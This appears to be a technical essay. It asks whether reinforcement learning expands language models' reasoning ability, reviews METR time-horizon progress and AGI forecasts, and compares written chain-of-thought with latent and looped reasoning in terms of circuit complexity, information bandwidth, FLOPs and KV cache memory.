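Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

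Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written valid reasoning at least once for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The base models also assigned high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, which suggests that they could already produce it. Training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did raise pass@k at every k the researchers tested.

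Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time. They left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested that models might learn more from tasks that involve interacting with an environment over many turns.

An early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), argues that pass@k gives base models too much credit because it counts a correct answer even when the reasoning is wrong. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, and concludes that the training does promote correct reasoning.

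Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate its pass@256 is already within about one part in a quadrillion of 1. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on fewer ways of solving problems, so it loses solutions elsewhere. Most standard training is on problems of this kind.

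To test this, they tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve. A problem with a 0.2% success rate would also go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so some of the apparent gains could be luck. Stronger evidence came from a version that trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. (GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, so this version directly penalised the wrong attempts.)

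Chen and colleagues then built a method that focuses most of the training on problems the model hasn't solved. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method roughly matched the base model. All the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. The results show that this training doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weak evidence that it adds new ability.

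Work from late 2026 has not settled the matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, improves pass@256 without loss of accuracy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mostly makes a model more reliable where the base model already succeeds, but may add something new near the limit of what the model can do.

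The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can correct mistakes, so this is only a rough illustration. On a pass@256 test, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, although it only became more reliable at steps it already knew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, with experiments in which better performance on small steps let models complete combinations that the base model could not.

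A base model's one correct attempt in 256 is also useful only if someone can identify it. That is easy in a competition with an answer key, but a researcher working on an open problem often doesn't have one. Even on the more pessimistic reading of this training, then, reasoning in text could still make a lot of progress toward AGI.

### How far it has come

METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

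| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In the January data, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

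At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, 16 hours of human work corresponds to about 96,000 tokens of thought, which falls between the half workday and the workweek in his table. The models in METR's tests also use tools and read the results, so the gain doesn't come from longer chains of thought alone. A model that fails half the time is still far from replacing a skilled worker.

Benchmark scores have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected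 version in September 2026, according to QbitAI.

Astra's records can't count as evidence for text reasoning alone, because Astra reportedly loops its layers. Without Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 series ends at 30.16%, which is still a large rise in four months. Crediting that rise to text reasoning assumes that the Claude models are ordinary transformers, which outsiders can't verify. Pachocki says that better pretraining has also made OpenAI's models much smarter even without written reasoning.

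Aschenbrenner defined AGI by the ability to do AI research, so the companies' own figures on that work are the most relevant to his argument. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security (September 2026).

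Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits how these models learn, since a program can check whether code runs, but judging whether a finding is sound and worth having is much harder to automate.

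Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

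The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects AGI much later. In the institute's June 2026 report, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Forecasters with strong track records said 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

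If the panel is right, Aschenbrenner's case for text is much weaker, because researchers would have more than 20 years, rather than about three, to make recurrence practical.

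## Which problems need fewer steps when the steps are not written down?

Unwritten reasoning needs fewer steps on problems with many parts that a model can work on at the same time. A written step adds a single token to the text, while hidden states can carry many partial results forward together. If each step depends on the result of the previous one, not writing the steps down doesn't reduce their number. Written reasoning may have the advantage on problems that require repeated random trials, because an ordinary language model makes its random choices when it samples a token.

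These findings come from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input, n. Most depend on unproven conjectures. They also count steps, and a step inside the model can take far more arithmetic than a written one.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Suppose a text lists a series of shuffles of five cups in a row, and the task is to say whether every cup ends up where it started. Most people would follow the cups shuffle by shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if a standard conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this for lists of every length when it has to answer immediately.

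The proof treats the transformer as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so a circuit's depth, the longest path from input to output, shows how long it would take on unlimited parallel hardware. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays constant however long the input gets.
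- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs.

A transformer fits this description because each layer works on all positions at once and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC0.

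TC0 circuits can multiply and divide long numbers and add up long lists of them, so fixed depth alone doesn't force a model to write out the steps of 17 × 24. The cups problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, which allows only two-input gates but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. Most researchers believe NC1 contains problems outside TC0, and if it does, the cups problem is one of them. Under similar conjectures, TC0 circuits also can't solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

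Li and colleagues found a tighter limit for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits, as real models do. These transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

### What written steps add

Each written token gives the model its full depth again, and Li and colleagues turned this into a proof by having the model write one token for each gate of a circuit. The position embedding tells the model which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the values of those inputs from the text, and the feed-forward part computes the gate's output, which becomes the next token. T tokens are therefore enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep it is:

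SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n)]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve, and the right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve with about T(n) written steps. The proof also helps explain a 2022 experiment in which Jason Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before its answer. The model did no better than when it answered directly, presumably because the dots carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

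*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on how many steps it writes. The table combines its results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
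| In proportion to n | All regular languages, including the cups problem |
| In proportion to n² | Also finding out whether a path exists in a one-way network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. The cups qualify because five cups have only 120 arrangements. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical standard for a practical problem. But a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n³ steps would still need a billion written tokens for a 1,000-token input, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect so many passes through a large model to be impractical.

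Log n written steps add nothing beyond TC0 because a circuit can check every possible chain of thought in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so if each written token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. A real model's vocabulary gives many more chains, but their number is still polynomial in n. A chain of n tokens has 2ⁿ possibilities even with two symbols, which is far too many to check this way.

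*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already applied circuit complexity to arithmetic and linear equations. It also showed that written steps let a transformer do dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training transformers on the cups problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle did much better, even with few layers. To check whether these models did better only because they received more information during training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements at the positions of the input, without letting them read the results back. These models did worse than the ones that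 could read their own steps, especially with few layers.

### What loops add

Combining shuffles in pairs solves the cups problem faster. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as one combined shuffle, so eight shuffles can become four, then two, then one. That takes three rounds, because all the pairs in a round can be combined at the same time. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes 10 rounds, while a model that follows the cups in writing takes 1,000 steps.

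*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can use this kind of shortcut. It can recognise any regular language, and decide whether two points in a network are connected, in a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The same parameters work for every input length, unlike in an earlier construction. The model works in parallel by updating every position in the text in each loop.

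They also proved, assuming the usual conjectures, that the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n on the same problems. A written solution to the cups problem might still need fewer than n steps, such as (log n)², so the proven gap is smaller than the difference between 10 and 1,000 suggests.

An ordinary transformer can use the shortcut too if it has enough layers for the input. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to recognise regular languages in strings of up to 107 symbols and to solve connectivity in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. These figures imply that each doubling of the string requires four more layers, and each doubling of the network requires two. We can therefore infer little from the TC0 limit about inputs of realistic length. A large model that fails at the cups problem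 with 1,000 shuffles probably has enough layers but hasn't learned to use them this way.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a looped transformer can simulate a chain of thought using one loop per written step, as long as the model always picks the most likely token. The model keeps each intermediate result in its hidden states for the next loop instead of writing it out. So when tokens aren't chosen at random, a looped model with room for these results never needs more steps than a written chain of thought.

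### How large the advantage can get

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) extends the comparison to more kinds of problems and to continuous thoughts, the hidden states that Coconut feeds back in place of tokens. The paper describes a problem as a graph of small calculations, with arrows showing which results each calculation needs. The graph's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each calculation depends on the one before.

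A chain of thought can work through the graph one calculation per token, so its length is proportional to the graph's size. A looped transformer or a model with continuous thoughts can do all the calculations at one level at the same time, so its number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth. For example, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 calculations but has a depth of only 10.

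This speed requires a larger model. Xu and Sato let the hidden state get wider as the input gets longer, because it has to hold all the results of a level at once. In their construction, the bound on the latent model's parameters is larger than the bound for chain of thought by a factor of the graph's size. They also allow a different model for each input length. This is standard in circuit theory, but in practice one model has to handle inputs of every length.

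To prove that written steps can't always catch up, they used the classes above TC0. TCᵏ is defined in the same way, except that the depth can grow as (log n)ᵏ. The proof has three parts:

1. One pass through the layers is a TC0 computation. Repeating it (log n)ᵏ times gives a circuit in TCᵏ, and a wide enough latent model can also carry out any computation in TCᵏ. The two are therefore equally powerful.
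2. A chain of thought with (log n)ᵏ steps can be cut into (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log n steps each. By the argument about trying every possible chain, each block fits in TC0. The whole chain then fits in TCᵏ⁻¹.
3. If TCᵏ contains problems that TCᵏ⁻¹ does not, as most researchers expect, latent reasoning solves some problems that a chain of thought with the same number of steps cannot.

The result covers step counts that are powers of log n. A chain of thought with a polynomial number of steps can simulate any circuit of polynomial size, so it can solve these problems too, but it needs more steps.

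Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems that suit parallel computation. They gave the chain-of-thought models worked steps from a known algorithm and shortened the steps where necessary.

| Problem | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Combining shuffles | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Finding a path in a network | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
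| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Fewest edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

The looped models needed far fewer steps, as the theory predicts, although the chain of thought was slightly more accurate on two of the problems. The tests went up to 8 loops and 64 written steps, so either method might have done better with more. The step counts don't show which method used less compute, because each loop updates every position in the text.

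### Where random sampling helps

In Xu and Sato's comparison, written reasoning has its advantage on problems that involve counting solutions. For example, if each letter in "(A and B) or (C and D)" can be true or false, 7 of the 16 combinations satisfy the condition. When conditions of this form have hundreds of letters, nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions exactly, but a good estimate is possible.

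A well-known method starts by counting the combinations that satisfy each half of the condition. "A and B" holds in 4 combinations and so does "C and D", which makes 8 entries, but the combination where all four letters are true appears twice. The method picks one of the 8 entries at random and accepts it unless it comes from the second half and the first half also covers it. On average it accepts 7 out of 8 picks, so the estimated count is 7/8 of 8, or 7. With enough random trials, the acceptance rate gives a reliable estimate even when solutions are very rare.

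Theorists call such a method a fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). For a true count N, it returns an estimate between (1 − ε)N and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). A version without random choices is called an FPTAS, and nobody has found one for this counting problem.

A chain of thought can run an FPRAS by using sampled tokens as its random choices. In Xu and Sato's definition, a latent model makes no random choices until it writes part of its answer. If such a model could always match the chain of thought's estimates, it would be an FPTAS, which is deterministic. Their proof assumes that some problems have an FPRAS but no FPTAS. If so, the latent model must fail on some of them. The assumption covers problems whose solutions can be built piece by piece, with the remaining choices forming a smaller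 problem of the same type.

The same argument applies to choosing a solution at random. To pick one of the 7 solutions above with equal probability, a model that writes the letters in order has to make A true with probability 5/7, because A is true in 5 of the solutions. To get each probability right, it has to estimate how many solutions remain. In Xu and Sato's experiment with valid colourings of a graph, the chain-of-thought model spread its answers more evenly, while the looped model favoured a smaller set.

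This separation is less secure than the one for parallel problems. Many complexity theorists believe that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If a strong form of this belief is correct, every FPRAS has a matching FPTAS and the separation disappears. The result also assumes that latent models make no random choices, but a designer could add random numbers to the hidden state. Models with recurrence across tokens already sample a token at every position, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

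### Searching a small graph

Eight points, A to H, are connected by the one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G and G→H. The problem is to decide whether H can be reached from A.

A written search that goes level by level takes seven steps, adding B, C, D, E, F, G and H. A model might instead guess the right route and write only C, G and H. If it chose at random at each fork, it would succeed one time in four. Training can improve the guesses, so a written chain of thought doesn't always have to visit everything.

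A continuous thought can follow all the routes together. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, analyses how a transformer can do this. In simplified form, each point has its own vector, nearly at right angles to the others, and the thought is the sum of the vectors for all the points reached so far. Attention compares this sum with the starting point of every link in the prompt. Links that start at a point in the sum match it, and attention adds their end points. The thought therefore develops like this:

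```
{A} → {A, B, C} → {A, B, C, D, E, F, G} → {A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H}
```

The model reaches H in three steps and can then compare the sum with the vector for H to get the answer. The sum can't hold unlimited points, because the vectors interfere with each other. With random vectors of length 1 and about 4,000 numbers each, a sum of 100 points produces interference of roughly 0.16 against a signal of 1. For 1,000 points, it rises to about 0.5, and the model would start to confuse points it has reached with points it hasn't. Vectors chosen by training might interfere less.

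A looped transformer can also shorten the search by joining routes, as with the shuffles. It joins A→C and C→G into a route from A to G in one round, then adds G→H in the next. After k rounds, it has found every route of up to 2ᵏ links. The table compares the three methods on larger graphs, assuming the written search finds its target last.

| Graph | Written search | Continuous thoughts | Rounds of joining routes |
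|---|---|---|---|
| The eight points above | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A tree that forks in two at each of 10 levels | 2,046 | 10 | 4 |
| A single line of 1,000 links | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The continuous thought saves steps only where the graph branches, so it saves none on the line. Joining routes saves steps on both the line and the tree, but each step takes much more computation. A simple version checks every pair of points with every possible point between them, which is about 8.6 billion combinations per round on the tree. The written search needs to visit only about 2,000 points.

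### Whether training finds these solutions

The proofs show that suitable parameters exist but not that training would find them, and most of the constructions set the parameters by hand. Some evidence for small models is encouraging. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with hard regular languages, the number of layers a transformer needed to learn the task grew with log n, close to what their theory requires.

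*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines whether training would produce sums like the one in the graph example. It analyses a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to search one-way networks with continuous thoughts, and tracks how strongly attention prefers links that continue from the current points. If this preference kept growing, the model would follow only one route. Under mild assumptions the preference stays bounded, so the model keeps several routes open without being explicitly trained to. This mathematical result covers one simple task and may not carry over to a language model that has to learn thousands of tasks at once.

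Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped model with fewer than a million parameters in its core on a similar problem. Each position could attend only to its direct neighbours in the graph, so information moved one link per loop and the model couldn't save loops by joining routes. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of loops matched the number of links on the route, then jumped to nearly perfect. The model also handled longer routes than it had seen in training.

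*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a construction for any step-by-step computation and explains why a model might not learn it. The looped transformer performs L steps for each token it writes. With L = 3, it might write the state after steps 9, 12 and 15 but not the states in between. This cuts both the number of written tokens and the length of text that attention has to cover to a third.

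Neither the total number of sequential steps nor the total size of the KV cache falls. Zhou and Lu keep the number of learned parameters fixed and don't try to find parts of the computation that could run in parallel, so the loops only hide steps that the model still has to perform. The construction also assumes that the cache already contains the input in a suitable form, and the step counts exclude the work of putting it there.

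Zhou and Lu conjecture that larger values of L would make the computation harder to learn, but they did no experiments. A model trained to predict the next token gets a direct signal only about the states that appear in the text. With L = 100, it would have to learn 99 hidden steps between one written state and the next.

Chen's results suggest that missing supervision is not always a problem. His models learned from the final answer alone, with up to 16 loops per example in training. On the graph task, adding a training signal at every loop made the wider models worse at routes longer than those in training. But he trained each model on a single task with a clear right answer and matched the number of loops to the problem. A model learning from ordinary text doesn't get this kind of training.

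## How much compute does an unwritten step save?

Leaving a step unwritten saves no compute by itself. A continuous thought needs the same forward pass as a written token, and an extra loop through the model's layers adds arithmetic. Latent reasoning therefore uses fewer FLOPs only if the model can finish in far fewer steps. The main reason to expect fewer steps is that a hidden state can hold much more information than a token.

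### The bandwidth argument

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, nearly 7,900 times as much. Suppose a model has compared ten approaches to a problem and estimated how promising each one is. Writing this down might take 100 tokens, and therefore 100 forward passes, many of which would spell out what the model had already computed. Together, the tokens would carry at most 1,660 bits, a little over 1% of what one hidden state could nominally hold.

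*AI 2027* estimates that a hidden state carries more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. A token carries about as many bits as one 16-bit number, and a large model's hidden state contains several thousand such numbers, so the estimate is cautious by this measure. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates a ratio of about 2,700 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites the researcher Eric Drexler's point that, given such a large loss of information, it would be strange if the best language for these machines consisted of tokens that stand for sounds people make with their mouths.

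These ratios compare nominal capacities, and a model may be able to use only a small part of a hidden state. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses a formula that allows for this:

n written tokens: n × log₂ |V| bits

m hidden states: m × d × log₂ B bits

|V| is the size of the vocabulary, d is the number of coordinates the model can effectively use, and B is the number of values it can tell apart in each. With 500 usable coordinates and four distinguishable values in each, a hidden state holds 1,000 bits. That is less than 1% of the nominal figure, though still 60 times as much as a token.

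Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single input vector can store. They froze a language model, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model could predict at least 99% of the tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the vector's nominal capacity of 65,536 bits. That is only about 3 bits per token, because the model could already guess much of the text. Written reasoning may therefore carry even less information per token than the 16.6-bit limit suggests.

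However, Kuratov and colleagues had to optimise a new vector for every passage. Encoders that compute their vectors directly from the text can typically replace no more than ten tokens per vector without loss. A continuous thought is closer to these encoders' vectors, since the model has to produce it in one forward pass. It doesn't have to preserve exact wording, so ten isn't a strict limit for reasoning, but it is a more realistic guide than 7,900. *Reflections on Neuralese* estimates that Coconut cut the number of reasoning steps to between a third and a tenth. The nominal ratio for GPT-2, the model Coconut used, is nearly 800.

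Some of the information that sampling discards may be worthless. *13 Arguments* suggests that tokens may divide the space of hidden states along the distinctions that matter, in which case dropping the rest loses little. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that hidden states can carry noise and spurious correlations along with useful results.

The comparison also leaves out the KV cache, as nostalgebraist objected. Ouro-1.4B, an open looped model, runs its 24 layers four times per token. *LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the model stores 768 KiB of keys and values for every token. One pass through the layers produces a quarter of this, about 1.6 million bits, or 48 times the nominal capacity of the model's hidden state. An ordinary transformer with the same layers would also store about 1.6 million bits per token. Later tokens can use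 all of this in their higher layers, so the written token is a bottleneck only for results that have to go back to the first layer. The number of steps latent reasoning saves therefore depends on how often a problem requires results to go back, and on how many words they would otherwise take.

### When latent reasoning uses fewer FLOPs

A continuous thought avoids only the arithmetic of the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. That step is less than 3% of the forward pass's arithmetic for a model with 30 billion active parameters, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

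With N active parameters, the three methods cost approximately:

- **Written reasoning:** 2N × T, for T tokens
- **Continuous thoughts:** 2N × K, for K vectors
- **Looped reasoning:** 2N × r × T′, for T′ tokens with the whole stack run r times

Continuous thoughts save arithmetic if K is smaller than T. A looped model saves arithmetic only if T′ is smaller than T/r, so a model that loops twice has to write less than half as much text. If only half of the parameters are in the loop, a model that loops twice uses 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token and breaks even when it writes two-thirds as much text.

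| Reasoning with N = 30 billion | FLOPs | Compared with 1,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written tokens | 6 × 10¹³ | 100% |
| 100 continuous thoughts | 6 × 10¹² | 10% |
| 500 tokens, whole stack looped twice | 6 × 10¹³ | 100% |
| 500 tokens, half of the parameters looped twice | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 75% |
| 1,000 tokens, whole stack looped twice | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 200% |

Real looped models can use much more compute per token than ordinary models. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares Ouro-2.6B, which also runs four loops, with two ordinary models on a mathematics competition. Ouro uses 6.75 times as many FLOPs per token as Qwen3-1.7B and 2.63 times as many as Qwen3-4B. To match Qwen3-4B's total compute, Ouro would have to answer in 38% as many tokens.

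In long texts, the cost of attention makes shortening the chain more valuable. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the cost of one token at context length C as

2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × C

A model with 30 billion parameters and hidden states of 8,192 numbers would have about 37 layers. If its attention heads together are as wide as the hidden state, the second term equals the first at about 50,000 tokens. Replacing 1,000 tokens with 100 vectors cuts compute by close to the expected factor of 10. Replacing 50,000 tokens with 5,000 vectors cuts it by a factor of about 14, because there are fewer positions and each attends to fewer earlier positions.

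Latent reasoning doesn't shorten the prompt or the answer, so the overall saving is smaller than the saving on the reasoning alone. If the answer takes 200 tokens, replacing 1,000 tokens of reasoning with 100 vectors cuts generated positions from 1,200 to 300, a factor of four. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender system in which latent reasoning cut the average output from 2,840 tokens to 122, a factor of 23, but the measured cost of inference fell by 71.1%, a factor of about 3.5.

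The break-even formulas also assume that a company would use latent reasoning to make its model write less. In the comment on Arike's article, nostalgebraist asked whether latent and written reasoning are substitutes or complements. GPT-4 could presumably do some things in one forward pass that GPT-3.5 had to write out, but people used it on harder problems and had it write just as much. If people use looped models the same way, the models may be more capable without using less compute. nostalgebraist also asked whether the extra compute would help more in a larger ordinary transformer. Two loops of a 30-billion-parameter model take as much arithmetic per token as one pass through a 60-billion-parameter model, so looping is worthwhile only if it works better than the larger model.

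### Delay, memory and the number of users

Using fewer continuous thoughts shortens the delay, as writing fewer tokens does. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measured this on one chip that answered one question at a time. Compared with written reasoning, the CODI method was 2.0 times as fast and kept 94% of the accuracy. PCCoT was 3.9 times as fast and kept 91%, while the paper's own method matched PCCoT's speed and kept 97%. The models were small, so these speedups may not carry over to large models serving many users.

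For loops, fetching data from memory matters more than arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues estimate the time a model needs to generate one token for each of B conversations as

time = fixed time + (parameters fetched + B × cache fetched per conversation) / memory bandwidth

The sizes in bytes of Ouro-1.4B's parameters and cache can be compared with those of two ordinary models built from layers of the same size, each holding a conversation of 8,192 tokens.

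| Model | Arithmetic per token | Parameters stored | Parameters fetched per step | Cache per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 1 | 2.5 GB | 2.5 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 24 layers, run four times | 4 | 2.5 GB | 10 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 96 different layers, run once | 4 | 10 GB | 10 GB | 6.4 GB |

As with Nanbeige, looping saves only stored parameters. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) found that their looped model with 1.4 billion parameters decodes about as fast as an ordinary one with 3.9 billion when both use equal compute. At 16 bits per parameter, the looped model needs about 5 GB less storage.

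The storage saving from looping matters less as the number of users grows, because each conversation needs its own cache. At the batch size that gave Ouro-1.4B its highest throughput with contexts of about 8,000 tokens, the cache made up 84% of the data fetched. The cache also limits how many conversations fit on a chip. With 80 GB free for caches, a chip can hold 12 conversations with the looped model, or 49 with the same layers run once. Looping saves 7.5 GB compared with 96 separate layers, which is enough for one more conversation. On a phone or laptop, which has little memory and usually serves one person, that saving could determine whether the model can run.

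Developers can shrink the cache by letting loops share entries. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the number of cache entries with and without sharing:

separate caches: L × r × T

shared cache: L × [T + (r − 1) × w]

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of loops and T the number of tokens so far. Each loop after the first keeps its own entries only for the last w tokens. With 24 layers, four loops, 8,192 tokens and a window of 64 tokens, sharing makes the cache 3.9 times smaller, or about the size it would be without loops.

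*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) compared several architectures and found that sharing a cache between loops harms some looped models. Short tests can miss this damage. Ouro's developers reported a loss of at most 2 points when every loop read the last loop's cache. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on the version trained to reason, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, its score on a mathematics test fell by 44.4 points. When only the third loop read the fourth loop's cache, the loss was at most 1 point.

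Compressing the cache is another option. *FlashLoop* (2026) reports a cache up to 6 times smaller and up to 1.64 times the speed, with accuracy largely intact. Developers can also compress the caches of ordinary models, so a fair comparison has to allow compression for both kinds of model.

Loops don't have to multiply the delay if the chip has idle arithmetic units. *InfuseLoop* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that staggers the loops. In each step, the model runs the first loop for one future prediction, the second loop for the prediction before it, and so on up to the last loop, which produces the next token. These loops run at the same time and share one fetch of the parameters. For each prediction, the first loops have to start before the model has written the most recent tokens, and each later loop adds the newest one.

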